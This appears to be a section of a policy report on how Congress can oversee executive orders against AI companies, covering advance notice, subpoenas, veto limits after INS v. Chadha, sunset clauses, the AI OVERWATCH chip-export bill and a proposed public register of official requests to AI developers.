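**Advance notice** lets committees object before officials act. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress of a major arms sale, usually 30 days ahead. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) reports that members have since introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, none of which stopped a sale. Committees have more influence before the formal notice. The State Department tells them about a sale privately, typically 20 to 40 days earlier, and generally waits if a chair or senior minority member places a hold on it. But the department honors holds only by custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel. In 2019, the first Trump administration bypassed the review of sales to Saudi Arabia by declaring an emergency.

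A president can also break a notice rule. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier without giving the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had spent money illegally, but nobody was punished. A law on AI orders should therefore make an order invalid if the committees do not receive it within 24 hours, so that the company could ignore it.

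Periodic reports often arrive late or omit awkward information. The Pentagon's section 3252 notices about Anthropic lacked the discussion of milder measures they were supposed to include, and the omission had consequences only because Anthropic sued. Congress can also ask for the reasoning behind an agency's conclusions. The defense law passed in December 2025, for example, lets it see the Pentagon's legal analysis on autonomous weapons, as Lawfare noted.

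Members of Congress can learn about a secret program in a classified briefing and still be unable to act on what they learn. The Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about its warrantless wiretapping. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers. He could do little more than keep a copy of the letter. When members are briefed on an AI model, they need engineers with security clearances to attend with them.

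**Subpoenas** work slowly against the executive branch. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in 2019, and he testified in 2021, after the president he had served left office. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt of Congress, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold documents on the president's instructions. Companies usually comply with subpoenas, so subpoenaing OpenAI may be a faster way for a committee to learn what officials asked of the company.

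**Funding conditions** work best when officials need the money. The same 2025 defense law withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave committees unedited video of its strikes on boats. But presidents can sometimes find money elsewhere. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for border barriers, and he used an emergency declaration to take another $3.6 billion from military construction. A funding condition could stop the government from buying shares in an AI company, but it would do little against an export letter, which costs almost nothing to send.

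**Inspectors general** investigate federal agencies from the inside and can read agency files without a subpoena. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. That September, a judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and fire them again.

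**The GAO** is better protected, since its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. Its investigations usually take months or years, so it cannot stop a three-week shutdown. But it could help expose favoritism by comparing every AI decision from the past year to see whether officials treated similar models alike. Agencies can resist its requests, and in 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

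**Whistleblower protection** depends on having someone to enforce it. The board that hears appeals from federal employees who allege retaliation lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, so it could not decide any appeals. In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the acting Director of National Intelligence kept it from Congress for weeks. The inspector general, who had judged the complaint urgent, told congressional committees that it existed, and Trump later fired him. A new law should let government testers and AI company employees take complaints directly to members of both parties on the relevant committees.

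Most of these tools also work only if a committee chair wants to use them, which is unlikely when the president's party controls Congress. The 2018 export law partly addresses this by entitling both the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee to licensing information on request. Drafters could extend that right to every order against an AI supplier, with a five-day deadline for providing the information.

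### Why Congress cannot veto an order

Congress once had a simpler check. Clauses in about 200 statutes let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by their own vote. The House used one to overturn the attorney general's decision to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, so it has to pass both chambers and go to the president, who can veto it.

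The National Emergencies Act contained one of these clauses until 1985, when Congress replaced it with a requirement for a joint resolution, which the president can veto like a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. So 34 senators can keep an order in force even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to end it.

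In March 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's border emergency, with 59 senators in favor. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress passed another resolution that autumn, but he vetoed it too, and the Senate failed to override him. A resolution succeeded in 2023, when President Biden signed one ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it himself.

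The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Congress largely ignored this requirement for more than four decades. Congressional leaders can also obstruct a vote. Committees normally have 15 calendar days to act on a resolution to end an emergency, but in March 2025 House leaders adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies.

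If an order instead lapses without approval, the president has to win enough votes in Congress to keep it. The Congress that sits from January 2027 shows how much difference this makes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported that Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and Republicans 169 and 44, with a few seats undecided. The table assumes that every member votes and that each party otherwise votes together.

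| Rule in the statute | Votes to end the order | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The order continues unless Congress disapproves | Two-thirds of both chambers: every Democrat, plus 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives |
| The order lapses unless Congress approves | None, since inaction is enough | Majorities in both chambers: every Republican, plus five or six Democratic senators and 39 to 49 Democratic representatives |

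The approval rule also needs to guarantee a vote and limit debate. Otherwise, 41 senators could end any order by filibustering its renewal. A minority already has as much power in the other direction, because 34 senators can keep an order in force.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power, or an order issued under it, on a set date unless someone renews it, and drafters can use both kinds. Under the clauses proposed earlier for halt orders, a court could keep a model off the market for a total of about 90 days. If the danger lasted longer, Congress could extend the halt by joint resolution. An allocation order or a supply-chain exclusion might lapse after 180 days unless Congress approved it. Ordinary priority orders would have to be exempt, because the Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of them a year.

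Members of Congress may let a necessary order lapse because they are away or arguing about something else. The Defense Production Act lapsed for weeks in late 2025, though both parties wanted to keep it. A guaranteed vote reduces this risk but does not remove it. After a lapse, officials could issue a new order if new evidence appeared, but the statute should forbid one based on the same facts. Otherwise, a Secretary could sign an identical order the next morning. A resolution against a named company might look like a bill of attainder, so Congress should word its approval to extend the restriction on a model because of what that model can do.

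An AI order that expires automatically also needs an end date that nobody can dispute. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to withdraw forces from "hostilities" that Congress has not authorized. In 2011, American aircraft were still striking Libya after the 60 days, but the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities. If an AI order ended when "the emergency" was over, an administration could likewise argue that the emergency was continuing.

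An expiry date on the power itself gives Congress a chance to change it. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the provision it relied on was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law ending the bulk collection. Reformers would have had much less leverage if the provision had been permanent. But Congress can also renew a power without reviewing it, as it did with the Defense Production Act in September. Setting the expiry date in June of an odd-numbered year would at least keep the renewal out of the usual autumn and December rush over spending.

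### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a new form of oversight over AI chip exports. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced it in response to the administration's decision to let China buy more powerful chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026.

The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, Russia and other "countries of concern." For somewhat weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two committees before approving a license, which Congress could block. In June, Mast offered a version as an amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give the committees the proposed license, the quantity, the buyer and the analysis behind the department's claim that the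 sale is safe. They would also get any alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, so officials could not easily hide a disagreement.

The blocking procedure is weaker. The department must wait 30 days, or 60 if it submits the papers between July 10 and September 7, but Congress always has only 30 days to enact a resolution, which requires the president's signature or a vote by both chambers to override his veto. The president could take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto the resolution, so if the papers arrived on March 1, Congress would have to pass it by about March 17 to leave time for an override. The text does not guarantee a vote in either chamber, so a chamber's leaders could let a license stand by not holding one. The arms-sales law, by contrast, lets senators force a vote.

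Khawam does not expect the resolutions to stop many sales. He thinks the notice would matter more, because it would make a controversial sale public and force the administration to defend it. But Congress's influence over arms sales depends on private negotiation, and he doubts that such negotiation will develop under an administration that opposes the bill.

Opponents of the bill argue that it would slow trade and drive customers away. Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, calculates in the Washington Examiner (*Say no to veto*, 2026) that leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad, which pays for their research. He fears that allies will avoid a supplier whose sales depend on politics in Congress, and he would rely on hearings and classified briefings instead. The revenue argument has some force for China, a market worth tens of billions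 of dollars. It is weaker for allies, because the license review covers only countries of concern and the bill would make it easier for trusted American cloud companies to install chips elsewhere. Past hearings and briefings also give little reason to think they would be enough.

The bill made it into the final defense legislation despite White House opposition. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Semafor reported that the White House still opposed OVERWATCH and two other chip bills in August, while conservative groups pressed House leaders to include them. On December 8, negotiators finished the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

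In WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), Republican Senator Jim Banks says the OVERWATCH provisions would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that sales of weaker chips are safe. His list of key provisions does not include a blocking resolution. If the final text has none, Congress would get the information but have no special procedure for acting on it. Banks presents the measure as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", which may have made it easier to pass.

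For AI models, drafters could copy the bill's notice requirement but reverse what happens if Congress does nothing. Under the bill, the export goes ahead, which makes sense because the company wants to make the sale. An order to shut down a model burdens a company that objects, so the order should end if Congress does not act.

### What Congress did about the disputes of 2026

Members of Congress asked questions about the June order, but Congress passed no law in response. According to Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, asked for answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting. They asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26, but there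 is no public sign of a written reply to the letter. None of the four members led a committee responsible for export controls, so the 2018 law gave them no right to the information.

At a routine budget hearing in July, weeks after the order, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. He said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on depends on an interagency process, so a court would have wanted to know that there had been no review.

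The main attempts to use the defense bill addressed related but different problems. Mast's amendment covers chips but not AI models, and Representative Davidson's would have limited the Defense Production Act. Neither would have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic or the Commerce Department from sending the June letter.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on investigations, expects them to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas. It predicts they will ask whether industry pressure influenced chip licenses, whether the Commerce Department's testing center is still independent, and how the Pentagon's relations with AI developers have affected its purchases. They may also examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations for the White House ballroom. Two senior Democrats have already opened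 an investigation into chip sales to China.

The new committee chairs will have subpoena power but not the votes to override a veto. A fight over executive documents could outlast the two-year Congress, so the chairs could start with the companies' records of the June talks and of the request to delay GPT-5.6. They could also attach limits to spending bills that the president needs. WilmerHale expects members to ask companies about bias in their models' answers. A chair who can summon a chief executive can also improperly pressure a company over its models' answers, so disclosure rules should cover Congress too.

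### What officials should publish, and when

Officials do not have to publish an is-informed letter. The public learned of the June order from Anthropic and of the 2022 letter to Nvidia from that company's filing with the securities regulator. A privately owned lab that wanted to keep officials happy could say nothing, and its customers might never know why a product had disappeared.

Much of what Congress wanted to know about the June order was not secret. Nine of the twelve questions to Lutnick were about law, procedure and timing, and the other three were about the evidence of danger or tests of models. A statute could separate the same two kinds of information.

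| When | What officials release | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of the order taking effect | The full order, except for classified passages; its legal basis; the official who signed it; the company and model version; the users affected; the end date; the milder steps considered | Everyone |
| Within 7 days | A summary of the evidence and the company's reply | Everyone |
| When the company has fixed the fault, or after 90 days if that comes first | Test results, comparisons with rival models, any dissent by the testers, and the terms of a settlement | Everyone, with details useful to attackers removed |
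| Classified, with a fresh decision every year | Intelligence sources, working attack code and the questions used in secret tests | The judge; the company's cleared lawyers and engineers; relevant committee members of both parties and their cleared staff; the GAO |

Publishing an order quickly could alert attackers to a flaw in a model, which is a good reason to keep the initial warning private during the 72 hours the company has to repair it. Once the model is off, disclosing the order is much less dangerous. The technical description can be published later, because someone might use the same trick on another company's model.

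Officials will also be tempted to classify whatever embarrasses them. The executive order on classification already forbids this, but the executive branch enforces it against itself. A better rule would require officials to list each item they withhold and explain the harm its release would cause, and would let a judge release any item whose explanation was inadequate. The OVERWATCH amendment addresses a similar problem by limiting what a public resolution to block a license may reveal from the application to the buyer's name and the type and quantity of chips. Members of Congress can then debate the sale without exposing the company's other commercial secrets.

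### A public register and a duty to report requests

Published orders will be hard to compare if they are spread across several departments' websites. Congress could require one public register of all federal action against AI suppliers, including allocation orders, supply-chain exclusions, export letters and halts. Each entry would list the statute, the model, the start and end dates and any court case. The register could show routine priority orders as yearly totals for each company, and departments could report classified contracts only to the committees.

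The register should also cover programs that the government calls voluntary. Anyone could then see whether officials had reviewed one developer's model faster than a rival's, and ask for an explanation. The GAO could use the review dates to decide which cases to examine, though the dates alone would not prove favoritism, since the model that took longer to review might be more dangerous.

Informal requests are harder to record because nobody has to write anything down. The statute should cover any request by a federal official, including White House staff and members of Congress, that a company do one of the following:

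- delay, restrict or withdraw a model
- change how a model answers questions on political or public issues
- give or refuse a particular customer access
- transfer shares to the government

An engineer who reports a software bug would not have to file anything, but an official who asks the company to postpone a launch because of the bug would.

The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it in person about most pending rules to file a public summary of the conversation, normally within two business days. A similar rule for AI should require both the official and the company to file, because a request that appeared in only one set of reports would show that the other party had left it out. The company's report matters most when the president contacts the company himself, since he could claim executive privilege over his own records. Publication could wait 30 days,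 or longer if a judge agreed that it would expose an unrepaired flaw.

Under this rule, the public would have had an official record of the request to delay GPT-5.6, including who made it and what reason they gave. OpenAI disclosed the request, but another developer might not. A company that wants a contract or an easy review has good reason to keep an official's request secret, and a fine may not deter it. The law should also protect employees who reveal an unreported request and forbid agencies from penalizing a company for refusing one.

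Some officials will still pass messages through an investor or a mutual friend. The rule could cover requests made on an official's behalf, though investigators would struggle to prove them. The rule would at least give cautious officials a reason to put requests in writing, and company lawyers a reason to ask for them in writing.
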